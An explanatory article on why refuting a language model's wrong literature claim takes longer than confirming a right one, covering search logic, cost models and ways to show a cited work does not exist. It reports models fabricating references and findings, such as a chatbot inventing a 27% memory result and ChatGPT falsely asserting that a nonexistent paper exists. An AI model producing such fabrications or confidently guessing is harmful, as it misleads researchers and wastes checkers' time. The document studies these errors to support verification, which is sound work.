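# Why a wrong answer from a language model can take longer to check than a right one in literature research

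## What does it mean to check a model's answer against the literature?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can answer a question about the scientific literature in seconds, often with references. Some of those answers are wrong, and some of the references are to papers that don't exist. A researcher who wants to rely on an answer therefore has to check it against published sources. This can take longer when the answer is wrong, because a single passage can be enough to confirm a right answer, but the researcher may read many papers looking for evidence of a wrong one.

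Suppose a biologist asks a model twice whether honeybees can do arithmetic. In one reply, the model says they can learn to add one item to a group or take one away. In the other, it says they can learn to multiply. Both replies are fluent, and neither includes a reference.

To check the reply about adding one, the biologist searches for honeybees and arithmetic and finds *Achieving arithmetic learning in honeybees and examining how individuals learn*, which discusses an experiment that Howard and colleagues published in 2019. One sentence describes bees learning "adding and subtracting one element from an array of elements", which matches the reply. The search is then finished, although the biologist may want to read the methods as well.

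The reply about multiplication leads to the same paper. Its researchers write that they do not claim to have shown more complex arithmetic, and they list multiplication among the abilities that future work would have to test. The paper therefore doesn't support the claim, but it isn't evidence against it either, because another laboratory may have run the experiment later. The biologist goes through the papers that cite this one, tries other search terms, and looks at work on bumblebees in case the model mixed up the species. If nobody has ever taught a bee to multiply, each of these searches will find nothing, and after each one the biologist still can't be certain that no more are needed.

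Confirmation time is how long it takes to establish that a claim has support, when it does. Refutation time is how long it takes to establish that a source contradicts a claim or that no source supports it. Both terms refer to the time a sound check requires, though people may spend less. A biologist in a hurry could stop checking each reply after five minutes, and then both would have taken the same time.

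### Existence, attribution and truth

If the model attaches a reference, checking the answer means finding out whether the cited work exists, whether it contains what the answer attributes to it, and whether the claim is true, given the rest of the literature.

The first step has to be checking that the cited work exists. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) points out that a program that compares a claim with its source fails silently when the source's web address is invented. The obvious test is to look the work up in a catalogue. The procedure in *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) starts with OpenAlex, an open index of scholarly works, and adds a web search for ambiguous cases, because a real paper may not be in the index yet.

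Finding a paper's catalogue record does little to show whether the paper supports a claim. *sciwrite-lint* (2026), a program that checks scientific manuscripts, treats a catalogue entry as necessary but not sufficient. Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026) likewise argue in *Managing Verification Debt* that attaching a paper to a claim doesn't establish support until a person has read the paper and found the evidence in it.

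Either a claim or its attribution can be wrong while the other is right. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) studied "deep research reports", the long syntheses that models with search tools write. To plant a known error in one, they took a sentence about antibiotic resistance in soil that credited one observation to Guo and colleagues and another to Forsberg and colleagues, and swapped the names. Both papers exist and the observations are as sound as before, so only the attribution is false.

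The opposite case occurred without being planted. A model-written report stated that some researchers train dedicated reward models (models that score other models' output) to judge long texts. The cited paper does describe an earlier work this way, but according to the human checker, that work used existing language models as judges and trained no reward model. Anyone who read only the cited paper would have accepted the claim. This is why *sciwrite-lint* is designed to require that the evidence behind a cited paper also be sound.

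Even a faithful account of a sound study can be out of date. Huang and colleagues discuss a claim from an older test collection that ADHD medication does not raise the risk of serious cardiovascular events in young and middle-aged adults. Research from 2011 supports the claim, but newer studies with longer follow-up report a modest increase in cardiovascular disease. A reader who checked only the 2011 paper would miss this. The newer studies count a broader set of conditions, so one could argue that both findings are right and the claim needs rewording.

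The same question applies to the honeybee claim. MaBouDi, Barron and colleagues (2021) argue in *Non-numerical strategies used by bees to solve numerical cognition tasks* that bees can pass tests of number without using number. The "add one" result still describes what the bees did, but it is less certain that this should be called arithmetic.

The questions also differ in how much there is to search. *RefVerifier* (2026), a tool for peer reviewers, limits its evidence to the works that a manuscript cites, whereas general fact-checking systems search broad collections of text. A reader can get through all of a single cited paper but not all of the literature.

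### Supported, contradicted and unsupported claims

A claim here means one statement that a reader can check on its own. Huang and colleagues tested how well specialists judge such statements. They also set out criteria for whole sentences, which may contain several claims.

A sentence is supported when sources cover every factual element in it and are sufficient for the claim as stated. Any inference from the sources must be transparent and logically valid, and no equally or more credible source may contradict any part of the sentence. Read strictly, this last condition requires a separate search for contradicting sources, even when the checker has already found a supporting passage.

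A sentence is contradicted when a reliable source refutes at least one of its claims and nothing equally strong supports that claim. One report stated that the PILLAR trial had found in 2024 that 75% of US participants preferred an injectable HIV-prevention drug to daily pills. An expert found a registry entry showing the trial still under way, with completion expected in December 2025. The press release that the report cited dealt with other data and mentioned neither the trial nor the percentage. The expert rated the sentence "contradictory". That verdict rests mainly on the registry entry, because the percentage's absence from the press release shows only that the citation doesn't support the claim. The expected completion date rules out final results but not interim ones, so the verdict also depends a little on the expert not having found interim results that support the claim.

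An unsupported claim is one that no source supports or contradicts. Huang and colleagues label such claims "inconclusive", a label that also covers claims on which the evidence conflicts without a clear resolution. Their example is a sentence that called reinforcement learning, a method of training software by trial and error, the most promising approach to scheduling construction projects under changing conditions. The expert went through recent surveys and found praise for the method but little systematic comparison with its rivals, and nothing that contradicted the sentence.

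The word "unsupported" has a second use. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024), the source of the definitions that Huang and colleagues adapted, first labels contradicted and inconclusive claims separately, then merges them as "unsupported". Huang and colleagues do the same when they score software. The merger is convenient for a yes-or-no score, but it hides whether a checker found a refuting source or found nothing.

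Song and colleagues also specify the evidence, which the everyday wording leaves out. They split a claim $c$ into parts and judge it against a list of evidence $E_c$, which in their system holds at most ten Google results. "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California" has a part about the founding, a part about the year and a part about the place. The claim is supported if $E_c$ supports every part and contradicts none. It is inconclusive if, for some part, $E_c$ contains neither support nor contradiction, or contains both. "No support" therefore means only that the software found none in those results. They can't show whether support exists in any other source, which the biologist with the multiplication claim also wants to know.

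When a claim is split into parts, refuting it can take less evidence than confirming it. A wrong year is enough to refute the NVIDIA sentence, while confirming it takes evidence of the founding, the year and the place.

Huang and colleagues give the label "none" to opinions, research questions and announcements of future work, which contain nothing to check.

### Two better-known asymmetries

The difference between confirmation cost and refutation cost is easy to confuse with two other comparisons that have more familiar names.

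In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei uses the term "asymmetry of verification" for the fact that some problems are much easier to check than to solve. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but very little time to check. Answering a question in BrowseComp, a test of web research, can require browsing hundreds of websites, but a checker who has a candidate answer can search directly for whether it meets the conditions. Wei notes that some tasks lack this asymmetry, such as adding two 900-digit numbers, where checking the sum takes about as much work as calculating it.

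In 2013, the Italian programmer Alberto Brandolini proposed that refuting nonsense takes an order of magnitude more energy than producing it, a claim now known as Brandolini's law. Jeff Yates, a journalist at Radio-Canada, once needed three days to check a video about COVID-19 that its maker had produced in fifteen minutes. Wei cites the law as a case where verifying takes longer than proposing.

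In writing about AI in research, Celik and Al-Hashimi use "temporal asymmetry" for the gap between how quickly a model generates output and how slowly an expert evaluates it. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) uses "verification asymmetry" to mean that reviewing someone else's work, such as a 200-line script, can take more focused effort than doing it yourself.

All of these compare the work of making something with the work of checking it. When we compare a right answer with a wrong one, only the checking matters, because the model produces the "add one" reply and the multiplication reply equally easily, but the biologist needs longer to check one than the other.

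A finished Sudoku grid, one of Wei's examples, is quick to check whether it is right or wrong. The checker has to go through every row, column and box to confirm a correct grid, but one repeated digit is enough to reject a wrong one, so the wrong grid is if anything quicker to check. Wei's example of naming a Dutch soccer player is closer to literature research. Wei writes that a list of famous Dutch players would help the checker, but that verification would still take work in many cases. Presumably these are the cases where the name isn't on the list and can't be confirmed at a glance, since it may belong to an obscure player or to nobody.

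Celik and Al-Hashimi caution that evaluation is slow even when the model's contribution turns out to be sound, and that the time depends on how novel the contribution is, what evidence is available and how much the checker knows. A right answer to a hard question can easily take longer to check than a wrong answer to an easy one. Comparing the time it takes to check right and wrong answers is therefore meaningful only when the question and the checker are the same.

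### Why a model can produce a claim with no source behind it

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a very large body of text. *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science research* explains that a model trained this way predicts plausible continuations and does not retrieve verified facts. The plausible continuation is usually also true, but the sentence reads just as well when it is false.

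In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three popular models, without web search, for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each model gave a different title, university and year. All three titles, including "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games", were wrong, but each looked like a real dissertation title.

Kalai and colleagues' explanation depends on how often a fact appears in the training text. A model can learn spelling because it follows patterns, but birthdays follow none, so if the text doesn't give a person's birthday, there are 364 wrong dates for the one right date. In a simplified mathematical setting, they show that after this first stage of training, a model's rate of invented answers should be at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of the birthdays appear once,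 the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

Later training aims to correct such errors, but the way developers score models often rewards guessing. Most tests give a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores a tenth of a point on average, more than admitting ignorance would. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) proposes that tests state openly how they penalise errors, to give models an incentive to abstain.

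Kalai and Vempala (2023) argued in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that the statistics of the first training stage don't force a model to invent references, because publications tend to appear in the training text more than once. That seems right for well-known papers, but a little-read thesis may appear only once, as a person's birthday might, so the argument may not apply to it.

Search tools help because they let a model take references from real pages, but they do not remove the problem. Huang and colleagues examined reports from systems that search the web, and their list of error types still includes sources that do not exist. It also includes errors involving real sources, such as crediting a finding to the wrong paper or presenting the result of one small study as a general truth.

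## Why can the search stop early for a true claim but not for a false one?

A biologist who checks whether honeybees can learn to multiply is looking for at least one source that supports the claim. One example is enough to prove an existential statement (one of the form "there is at least one"), so the biologist can stop at the first good paper that reports multiplication in bees. To disprove that such a paper exists, the biologist would have to go through every source and find none.

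### Existential and universal statements

The philosopher Karl Popper (1959) described this difference in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* by comparing existential statements, such as "there are white ravens", with universal ones, such as "all ravens are black". One white raven would prove the existential statement and refute the universal one. But however many black ravens people see, there could still be a white one somewhere, because nobody can "search the whole world in order to establish that something does not exist". Popper called both kinds of statement "unilaterally decidable" because evidence can settle each in only one direction.

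Popper concluded that a claim that something exists, taken on its own, falls outside science because no observation could refute it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy article *Karl Popper* uses the example "unicorns exist". Failing to see a unicorn in one place doesn't show that there are none elsewhere.

That conclusion is too strong for claims about the literature. Popper also distinguished statements about all things in all places and times from statements about a finite group, such as the statement that no human being now living is taller than eight feet. Given enough time, someone could check that statement by measuring everybody. The papers published up to today are also a finite group, and a reader with unlimited time could in principle open each one. The biologist can't do this because it would take too much work and there is no complete list of papers to go through.

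A checker also needs only one passage to show that at least one source contradicts a claim. To show that a claim is unsupported, the checker has to establish that no source supports it and that none contradicts it, and no single passage can prove either. The strict definition of a supported claim also requires that no equally credible source contradicts it, which one supporting passage can't show.

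A wrong answer is quicker to check than a right one when the answer denies that something exists. Suppose the model had replied that nobody has ever taught a bee to multiply. One paper would refute that if it were wrong, but confirming it if it were right would take the long search, unless a recent review had already done it. Security flaws in software are similar. A single working attack is enough to show that a program has a vulnerability. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) points out that verifying that a program has none can take a full security audit, even if the program was fairly easy to write.

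### Certificates for "yes" and for "no"

A search can stop once it finds a certificate. In complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much work problems take, a certificate is information that makes the answer to a yes-or-no question quick to check. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, uses the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Nobody knows a method much faster than trying all the groups of 300, and there are far too many groups to try. But a list of 300 such users is a certificate for "yes", because a computer only has to look up 44,850 pairs to confirm that they are all friends.

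If no such group exists, there is no list to supply. A record of every group the computer tried and rejected would prove the "no", but it would be as impractically long as the search. Computer scientists don't know whether every "no" to such a question has some other, short certificate. They call this problem NP versus co-NP. NP is the class of questions for which every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check efficiently, and co-NP is the class for which every "no" has one. Go Check Yourself's *Complexity theory and proof complexity* (2026), an introduction to the open problems, compares the possibilities to "a short note or a very long book" explaining why a puzzle has no solution.

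Showing that no possibility works can take much less work than trying each one. In October 2026, OpenAI disproved the exponential-time hypothesis, a conjecture about formulas built from true-or-false variables. A formula with $n$ variables has $2^n$ possible assignments, and the problem is to decide whether any of them makes the formula true. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that, according to the hypothesis, every method takes at least $2^{cn}$ steps for some fixed $c$ above zero. OpenAI's algorithm takes fewer for large $n$, whatever the value of $c$. It also counts the assignments that work, so it can establish that there are none without trying each one. It is still far too slow to count as efficient, and it doesn't help with many related problems, such as finding the shortest tour through a list of cities.

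Sometimes a "no" does have a short proof. For example, each member of a group of 300 mutual friends must have at least 299 friends. If fewer than 300 people on Facebook have that many, the group can't exist, and there is no need to check any combinations of people.

Wrong answers to the same question can differ in how long they take to refute. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026), which examines when language models give in to users who insist on a wrong answer, includes logic puzzles with questions such as which pet the Dane owns. To reject "the Dane owns the dog", the model has to find a set of clues that cannot all hold if the Dane owns the dog. One clue may be enough, or the model may need to combine several. The paper therefore treats the effort of checking as a property of the claim rather than the task.

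The comparison with literature research is imperfect because a computer searching for the 300 friends has all the data about who is friends with whom, so an exhaustive search would end in certainty. The biologist doesn't have access to the whole literature and could read for years without becoming certain.

### When the literature provides a short "no"

A false claim can be ruled out quickly when there is a complete catalogue to check. If a model states that the March 2019 issue of a journal contains an article on multiplication in bees, the table of contents shows whether it does. Librarians rely on the same principle when they search for missing records, and their results are only as conclusive as the catalogue is complete.

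A fact about a study can also rule a claim out. In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Sam Illingworth (2026) recounts asking the chatbot Claude in April 2026 to summarise a 2018 paper that Illingworth wrote with Kirsten Jack. According to the summary, the paper proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%. The paper is actually about poetry workshops on environmental change with people living with mental health needs and with refugees and people seeking asylum. The researchers analysed the poems to learn what the participants knew and thought about environmental change. The study was qualitative, did not look at memory and contains no figure of 27%.

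Illingworth could reject the summary at once, but adds that if the paper had been somebody else's, the summary alone would not have revealed the error. A stranger would have had to open the paper, though probably not for long, because a single paper is a closed collection and searching the file for "27" and "memory" takes seconds. The description of the methods is even more useful, because a study that didn't measure memory can't have found a gain in it. This rules out the 27% and any other figure for memory the model might have attributed to the paper.

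Refuting the attribution doesn't rule out the claim about poetry. Another team may have measured a 27% gain in some experiment, and a reader who wanted to know whether anyone had would have to search the open literature again. If Claude had made the same claim without citing a paper, there would have been no methods section to check. Illingworth's case therefore shows that refuting an attribution can take little work, but it shows little about how much work it would take to refute the claim itself.

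Naming a paper helps because it limits where the checker has to look. Popper gives the example of a statement that there is a raven in a particular region of space and time. Unlike "there are ravens", this is a statement that a suitably placed observer can either confirm or refute. A pointer, meaning the exact place where an answer's support can be found, limits the search in the same way. Illingworth recommends asking the model for the title, author, year and link behind every factual statement, along with the exact sentence that supports it. Even if the model invents the sentence, the checker only has to search one document for it.

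Other details can also narrow the search. Popper recalls that the periodic table implied the existence of hafnium, element 72, but all attempts to find it failed until the physicist Niels Bohr predicted several of its properties. Similarly, the biologist has few clues about where to look if the model says only that "researchers have taught bees to multiply". If the model adds that a laboratory in Toulouse did it in 2022 with coloured shapes, the biologist can go through that laboratory's publications for the year. Finding no such study there refutes the detailed claim, but not the claim without those details.

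A checker who finds a supporting passage can still ask whether the study was sound, so checking has no natural end. Popper argued that every test has this problem, and that investigators deal with it by stopping at statements that are easy to test and that they are likely to agree on. A sentence on a particular page is a good place to stop because anyone with the paper can see whether it is there.

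### How many failed searches are enough?

Without a short proof that a claim is false, each failed search only makes it less likely that a supporting passage exists. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the size of the change. Search teams have used the same reasoning to find sunken ships.

Let $p$ be the chance, before any search, that a supporting passage exists, and let $d$ be the chance that one search finds the passage if it does. Suppose that the searches are independent and never turn up a passage that only seems to support the claim. After $n$ failures, the chance that the passage exists is

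$$\frac{p(1-d)^n}{p(1-d)^n + 1 - p}.$$

For example, among 1,000 claims with the illustrative values $p = 0.8$ and $d = 0.7$, 800 have a supporting passage. The first search finds 560 of these passages and misses 240. The other 200 claims have no supporting passage, so 440 claims remain unconfirmed, of which 240 (55%) have support. After the second search, 272 claims remain unconfirmed, of which 72 (26%) have support. The table continues the calculation and adds two other illustrative values of $p$.

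| Failed searches | Chance that a passage exists, $p = 0.5$ | $p = 0.8$ | $p = 0.98$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 80% | 98% |
| 1 | 23% | 55% | 94% |
| 2 | 8% | 26% | 82% |
| 3 | 3% | 10% | 57% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 3% | 28% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 1% | 11% |
| 6 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 3% |

Finding a passage that exists takes an average of $1/d$ searches, or about 1.4, where $d$ is the chance that a single search finds it. If the checker starts with a probability of $p = 0.8$ that a supporting passage exists, and calls the claim unsupported once that probability falls below 5%, an unsupported claim takes four failed searches. That is almost three times as many searches as a supported claim takes, and the checker still can't be certain that no passage exists.

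At $p = 0.98$ it takes six failed searches. The more reliable the model, the more likely it is that a failed search missed support that exists, so the checker needs more failures before calling the claim unsupported. If the checker stopped after four, which was enough for the less reliable model, 28% of the claims they called unsupported would in fact have support.

This means that each error takes more searches to establish when the model is more reliable, but the number rises slowly. With $d = 0.7$, making unsupported claims ten times rarer adds about two searches for each one. The total number of searches spent on errors still falls, because there are fewer errors. Among 100 claims at $p = 0.8$, the 20 unsupported ones take 80 searches in total, while at $p = 0.98$ the two unsupported ones take 12.

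The model's weakest assumption is that the searches are independent. A sensible checker tries the most promising search first, so later ones are less likely to succeed. If the chances of success are 70%, 50%, 30% and 20%, then four failures at $p = 0.8$ leave a 25% chance that the passage exists, compared with 3% in the table.

Different searches can also miss the same paper. *Generating New Knowledge by Retrieving Information* (Davies, 1990) discusses how literature databases don't cover everything and don't always retrieve what they do cover. Davies warns that, as a result, some inferences researchers take to be new will turn out to be in the literature already. Changing the search terms may solve a retrieval problem, but it won't turn up a paper that the database doesn't contain.

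Suppose that 10% of the supporting passages cannot be found by any of the searches. Of 1,000 claims at $p = 0.8$, 80 have a supporting passage that cannot be found and 200 have no supporting passage. These 280 claims remain unconfirmed no matter how often the checker searches, so the chance that an unconfirmed claim has support never falls below about 29%. At $p = 0.98$ it never falls below about 83%, so failed searches alone could never justify calling a claim unsupported.

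*A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) reaches a similar result for systems in which several critics check a model's claims. When the critics share a blind spot, adding more critics of the same kind can't bring the error rate below a certain level. Lowering it further takes a new kind of evidence, tool or expertise. The biologist may therefore learn more from a different database, or from emailing someone who studies bee cognition, than from a fifth set of search terms.

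### What wrong answers cost over many questions

A small share of wrong answers can take up a large share of the checking time. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 90 right, and that confirming a right answer takes 3 minutes while refuting a wrong one takes 30. The 90 right answers take 270 minutes to check and the 10 wrong ones take 300, so the wrong answers take up 53% of the time.

The researcher also still needs an answer to each of those ten questions. Let $a$ be the share of answers that are right, $C$ the confirmation cost, $R$ the refutation cost and $H$ the time it takes to answer a question by hand. Leaving aside the time spent asking the model, using it saves time if

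$$aC + (1-a)(R + H) < H, \quad\text{which means}\quad a > \frac{R}{R + H - C}.$$

If working by hand takes 20 minutes, the model saves time on average only if it is right more than $30/47$ of the time, or about 64%. A model that is right 90% of the time cuts the average time per question from 20 minutes to 7.7, while one that is right half the time raises it to 26.5. The threshold is high mostly because refuting an answer takes so long. If refuting took only 3 minutes, as confirming does, the threshold would be 15%.

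These results depend heavily on the assumed tenfold gap between 3 and 30 minutes. The search model gives a gap of about three to one at $p = 0.8$ if every search takes equally long. With 3 minutes to confirm and 9 to refute, the wrong tenth of answers would take 25% of the checking time, and the threshold would fall to 35%. The true gap may well be larger, because later searches often involve reading whole papers, while the first is a quick query. Illingworth estimates that looking up a figure in its source takes about two minutes and reading around it takes perhaps ten. That is one person's estimate, and it doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones.

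The threshold also depends on how much harder it is to find an answer than to check one. Zeng and colleagues measured this for language models by counting the calls to a web search tool that each task needed. On BrowseComp, the difficult test of web research, GLM-4.5 needed about 75 calls to find an answer and 18 to check one. On GAIA, another test, K2 needed 6.2 calls to find an answer and 5.8 to check one.

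Tool calls don't measure a researcher's time in minutes, but the contrast matters for the threshold. When finding an answer takes hardly longer than confirming one, a model has to be almost perfect to save any time. With $H = 4$, $C = 3$ and $R = 30$, it has to be right in about 97% of cases. If a researcher could look up a fact in a handbook, doing that first would usually be quicker.

### Giving up after a time limit

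One could object that a checker doesn't have to refute wrong answers. The biologist could set a limit of ten minutes per claim and drop any they haven't confirmed by then. In the example with 100 answers, this would cut the time spent on the ten wrong ones from 300 minutes to 100. If all the right answers could still be confirmed within the limit, using the model would save time whenever its accuracy was above about 37%, rather than 64%.

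The objection is correct that a limit caps the time any claim can take, however hard it would be to refute. But some right answers will run out of time, and the search formula gives their share of the dropped claims. With a limit of two searches and $d = 0.7$, the checker drops 9% of supported claims. These make up 26% of the dropped claims at $p = 0.8$ and 82% at $p = 0.98$, so when a reliable model's claim fails the test, the claim is usually right.

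*Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (2026) distinguishes two errors that a limited check can make: accepting an incorrect response and rejecting a correct one. A researcher who rejects every claim not confirmed within a strict time limit will accept fewer incorrect claims but reject more correct ones. The harm from rejecting a correct claim depends on its intended use. Leaving a background sentence out of an introduction does little harm, but leaving out an unconfirmed warning that two drugs interact could be dangerous if the warning is right.

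A time limit is also more likely to remove a true claim by mistake when its source is hard to find. The first search will turn up a passage in a famous paper, but even three searches may miss one in an old thesis, a conference volume or a journal in another language. A researcher who applies the limit consistently will rely more on well-indexed work, and may discard the obscure findings that made it worth asking a model.

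Running out of time does not establish that a claim is unsupported. The biologist can write "I found no study of multiplication in bees", preferably with a description of the searches, but not "no such study exists". The first statement is enough for many purposes, but a referee who suspects that an author invented evidence, or a researcher who wants to claim to be the first to run an experiment, needs something closer to the second.

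The limit can vary from claim to claim. *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* describes a method that learns which of several checks to use for each response. These checks need few resources, but the method can also use a reliable one, called an oracle, that needs more. The biologist could similarly allow two minutes for a passing detail and an afternoon for the claim on which a new experiment depends, then write to a specialist if the longer search finds nothing.

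## How do you show that a cited work does not exist?

A checker can look for a work in the place the reference cites, but if it isn't there, it may still exist somewhere else.

In *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, Naddaf and Quill (2026) examine a reference that a model generated for a 2025 study. It lists a 2022 article by Schleider, Abel and Weisz, "Single-session interventions for mental health: Current status and future directions", in the *Annual Review of Clinical Psychology*, volume 18, pages 351–378. The article doesn't exist, but almost every detail is plausible. Schleider studies single-session interventions, the other two have published with Schleider, and the volume fits the year.

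### Five places to look

The quickest check is the DOI (digital object identifier), a code that should lead to the article's web page. The DOI in the Schleider reference begins like the journal's real ones but leads to no publication, so the code is wrong. The article could still exist, because models often give real papers the wrong DOI. Naddaf and Quill describe an experiment in which the OpenAI model GPT-4o wrote six literature reviews with 176 references. Nearly 20% of the references were fabricated, and 45% of the others contained errors, often in the DOI. About 35 references were therefore fabricated and 63 were real but contained errors, so a faulty reference was more likely to be real than fabricated.

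Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Errors in AI-Assisted Retrieval of Medical Literature*, found that the free versions of five chatbots gave many wrong identifiers for references. They gave each chatbot the abstracts of 40 articles from leading medical journals and asked for ten related references per article, or 2,000 across all five chatbots. Only 624 references had a correct DOI, and 372 had a correct number in PubMed, the main index of biomedical research. Asking the chatbots to confirm the identifiers didn't seem to help.

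Gao and colleagues classed 47.8% of the references as complete misses, with rates from 11.2% for Grok to 78.5% for Gemini. A complete miss had no correct identifier and did not appear in the original article's reference list. A real paper can also meet both conditions, so these figures are not the share of fabricated references. The tests took place in the second half of 2025, and newer models may do better.

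The next step is to search for the title. If nothing comes up, that wording isn't in the index, but the real title may be slightly different. *Fabricated citations* (Topaz, Roguin and Gupta, 2026) gives the example of a reference to "Depression and anxiety in young adults with ID". The paper exists, but its title is much longer and spells out "intellectual disabilities". A search for the authors and a few keywords is more likely to find it than a search for the exact phrase.

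Finding the title doesn't prove that the work exists either. The librarian Aaron Tay explains in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* that Google Scholar may create a record from a reference alone when it can't match the reference to a document. Tay looked into one such record, which had 43 citations even though the paper doesn't exist. When Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT to find the paper, it replied that the paper existed and pointed to a web page that cited it. A title search therefore confirms a work only if it leads to the work itself, or at least to the publisher's page for it.

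The journal's table of contents is usually the best evidence. If the cited volume doesn't contain the article, the reference is wrong about where it appeared, but the article may still exist, because someone may have copied the wrong year or journal. The checker also needs access to the volume, which can be hard to get for small or old journals. When Naddaf and Quill checked references by hand, they tried the link, then a web search, then the journal's archives, and their procedure included the outcome "unable to check".

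A work can also exist in some form without being where the reference places it. Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo (2026), in *The Case of the Mysterious Citations*, checked the references in computing papers and found one with no related article at the cited location. The exact title appeared on ResearchGate, where researchers upload their own work, but the document had bulleted lists instead of paragraphs and its figures were empty. Its upload date was the submission deadline for the conference where the citing paper appeared.

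The author's publication list is the fourth place to look. If the work isn't on it, the list may be incomplete or the reference may name the wrong author. Asking the author can be quicker. Naddaf and Quill report that Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist who studies fabricated papers, received a notification that a dental journal had cited one of his publications, but he didn't recognise the reference. It listed *Nature* as the journal, and the title resembled that of a 2021 preprint (a paper posted without peer review). The dental journal later corrected the reference to cite the preprint. An author who denies writing the cited work may still have written something similar.

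Library catalogues such as WorldCat, which covers libraries around the world, show whether a book or journal exists. Vergano's *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals* mentions an invented journal, the *Journal of International Relief*. A catalogue search can refute a citation to such a journal at once, without a search for the article. When the journal is real, as in the Schleider reference, its catalogue entry doesn't show whether the article exists.

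If all five checks fail, the work could still exist, because the reference may contain so many mistakes that none of its details leads to it. Emilia Marcyk, who heads reference services at the Michigan State University Libraries, can't prove that an article doesn't exist, but can tell the reader "here's where I'd expect to find it, and I'm not seeing it" (WKAR, *Michigan librarians say they're being asked to find non-existent references*).

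### How a missing article can keep two librarians busy

In the Library of Virginia's *The Case of the Phantom Article* (2023), the librarian Rebecca Schneider describes a request for a journal article from the 1970s. A colleague, Dave Grabarek, had already failed to find it in the journal's print and digital versions or in online indexes. Schneider repeated the search, tried WorldCat and the journal database JSTOR, and then read the endnotes of the author's other books while Grabarek went through printed indexes.

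They had already looked in the journal and found that the article wasn't where it should be. They kept searching because a publication that is hard to find usually turns out to be real, with a mistake in the reference. Schneider once had a request for "Chicago in Black and White" and realised that the reader wanted Erik Larson's *The Devil in the White City*. Marcyk recalls that before ChatGPT, a cited work might be hard to obtain but almost certainly existed, so a few failed searches were weak evidence that it didn't.

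The search ended when the librarians looked more closely at the only page they had found that cited the article. It was a 300-word history post with repetitive language and a final paragraph that didn't fit the rest. Schneider recognised the style from samples of ChatGPT's writing. One of the three publications the post listed was real, and the other two, including the article, were invented. If the librarians had known from the start that the list came from a chatbot, they could reasonably have stopped after checking the journal.

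Some libraries have changed their routines accordingly. AskAway's *How to Handle AI Generated References* advises library staff to confirm with a search engine that an item exists before they look for it in a library system. The Library of Virginia plans to ask researchers to check their sources before sending a request and say whether any came from AI.

### Records that exist in only one copy

A published article has many copies and a known place in a journal. A letter in an archive may exist in a single copy, and archives often describe their holdings by box or folder, so the letter may not appear in any catalogue. To show that an archive doesn't have the letter, someone would have to open every box that could contain it, and another archive might still have it.

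Sarah Falls, chief of researcher engagement at the Library of Virginia, told Vergano that for staff "it is much harder to prove that a unique record doesn't exist". The library estimates that ChatGPT generated about 15% of the reference questions it now receives by email. Some of these cite fabricated publications or unique documents. Vergano doesn't explain how the library made the estimate.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which runs a large archive, has a similar problem. In the ICRC's *Important notice*, staff warn that chatbots may invent catalogue numbers, document descriptions and even platforms. They add that a reference may be untraceable because it is incomplete or because another institution has the document. They also assure readers that a missing record does not mean the ICRC is withholding information. A reader who believes the chatbot may well suspect that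 it is, and the archive can't easily prove otherwise.

The notice advises readers to check a reference's administrative history to determine whether it is genuine. This may sometimes save time. For instance, if an archive never used a certain series of catalogue numbers, an archivist could reject a reference to that series without opening any boxes.

It is also hard to show that a cited web page never existed, because a page that is missing today may have existed when the author cited it. Bienz and colleagues therefore left references to websites and blogs out of their results.

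### Typing errors, reworded titles and inventions

If a reference contains a typing error, the checker can find the real work and cite it correctly, but a fabricated reference has no real work to find.

However, an honest citation error can make a real paper look invented. Ojala (2026), in *Librarians, We Have a Hallucination Problem*, recalls "O. Uplavici", the supposed author of an 1887 paper on dysentery. The name is the paper's Czech title, meaning "About Dysentery", and the author was Jaroslav Hlava. Nobody corrected the mistake until 1938. A search for other works by O. Uplavici would have found nothing, as with an invented author, but anyone who opened the journal would have found the paper.

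Bienz and colleagues use the cited location to separate two kinds of false title. They call a title "rephrased" if that location has a similar work by the listed authors. They call a citation "fully mysterious" if web searches find nothing similar and the location either doesn't exist or contains an unrelated paper by different authors. The distinction shows whether there is a real paper to read, but not who made the mistake. A person may have retyped a title from memory, or a model may have reworded it while formatting a reference list.

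Many fabricated references combine parts of real ones. Joe Shockman, who runs the citation-checking company Grounded AI, calls them "Frankenstein" citations. They take longer to refute than crude inventions because each real part gives the checker something else to search. Someone checking the Schleider reference might suspect a wrong year and try the neighbouring volumes, then suspect a wrong journal and go through the publications of all three authors. Several of those papers will have similar titles, and the checker has to decide whether the reference is a garbled version of one of them.

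The authors named in a fabricated reference may make it slower to check. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) matched the names in references to nonexistent works with real researchers where they could. These researchers had published 68.8% more than those named in comparable real references, so someone checking a fabricated reference tends to have longer publication lists to search.

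Better models may invent fewer crude references, but the harder cases may remain. Bienz and colleagues tried and failed to get ChatGPT 5 to fabricate a reference completely, but its references still contained extra words, wrong authors and invalid DOIs.

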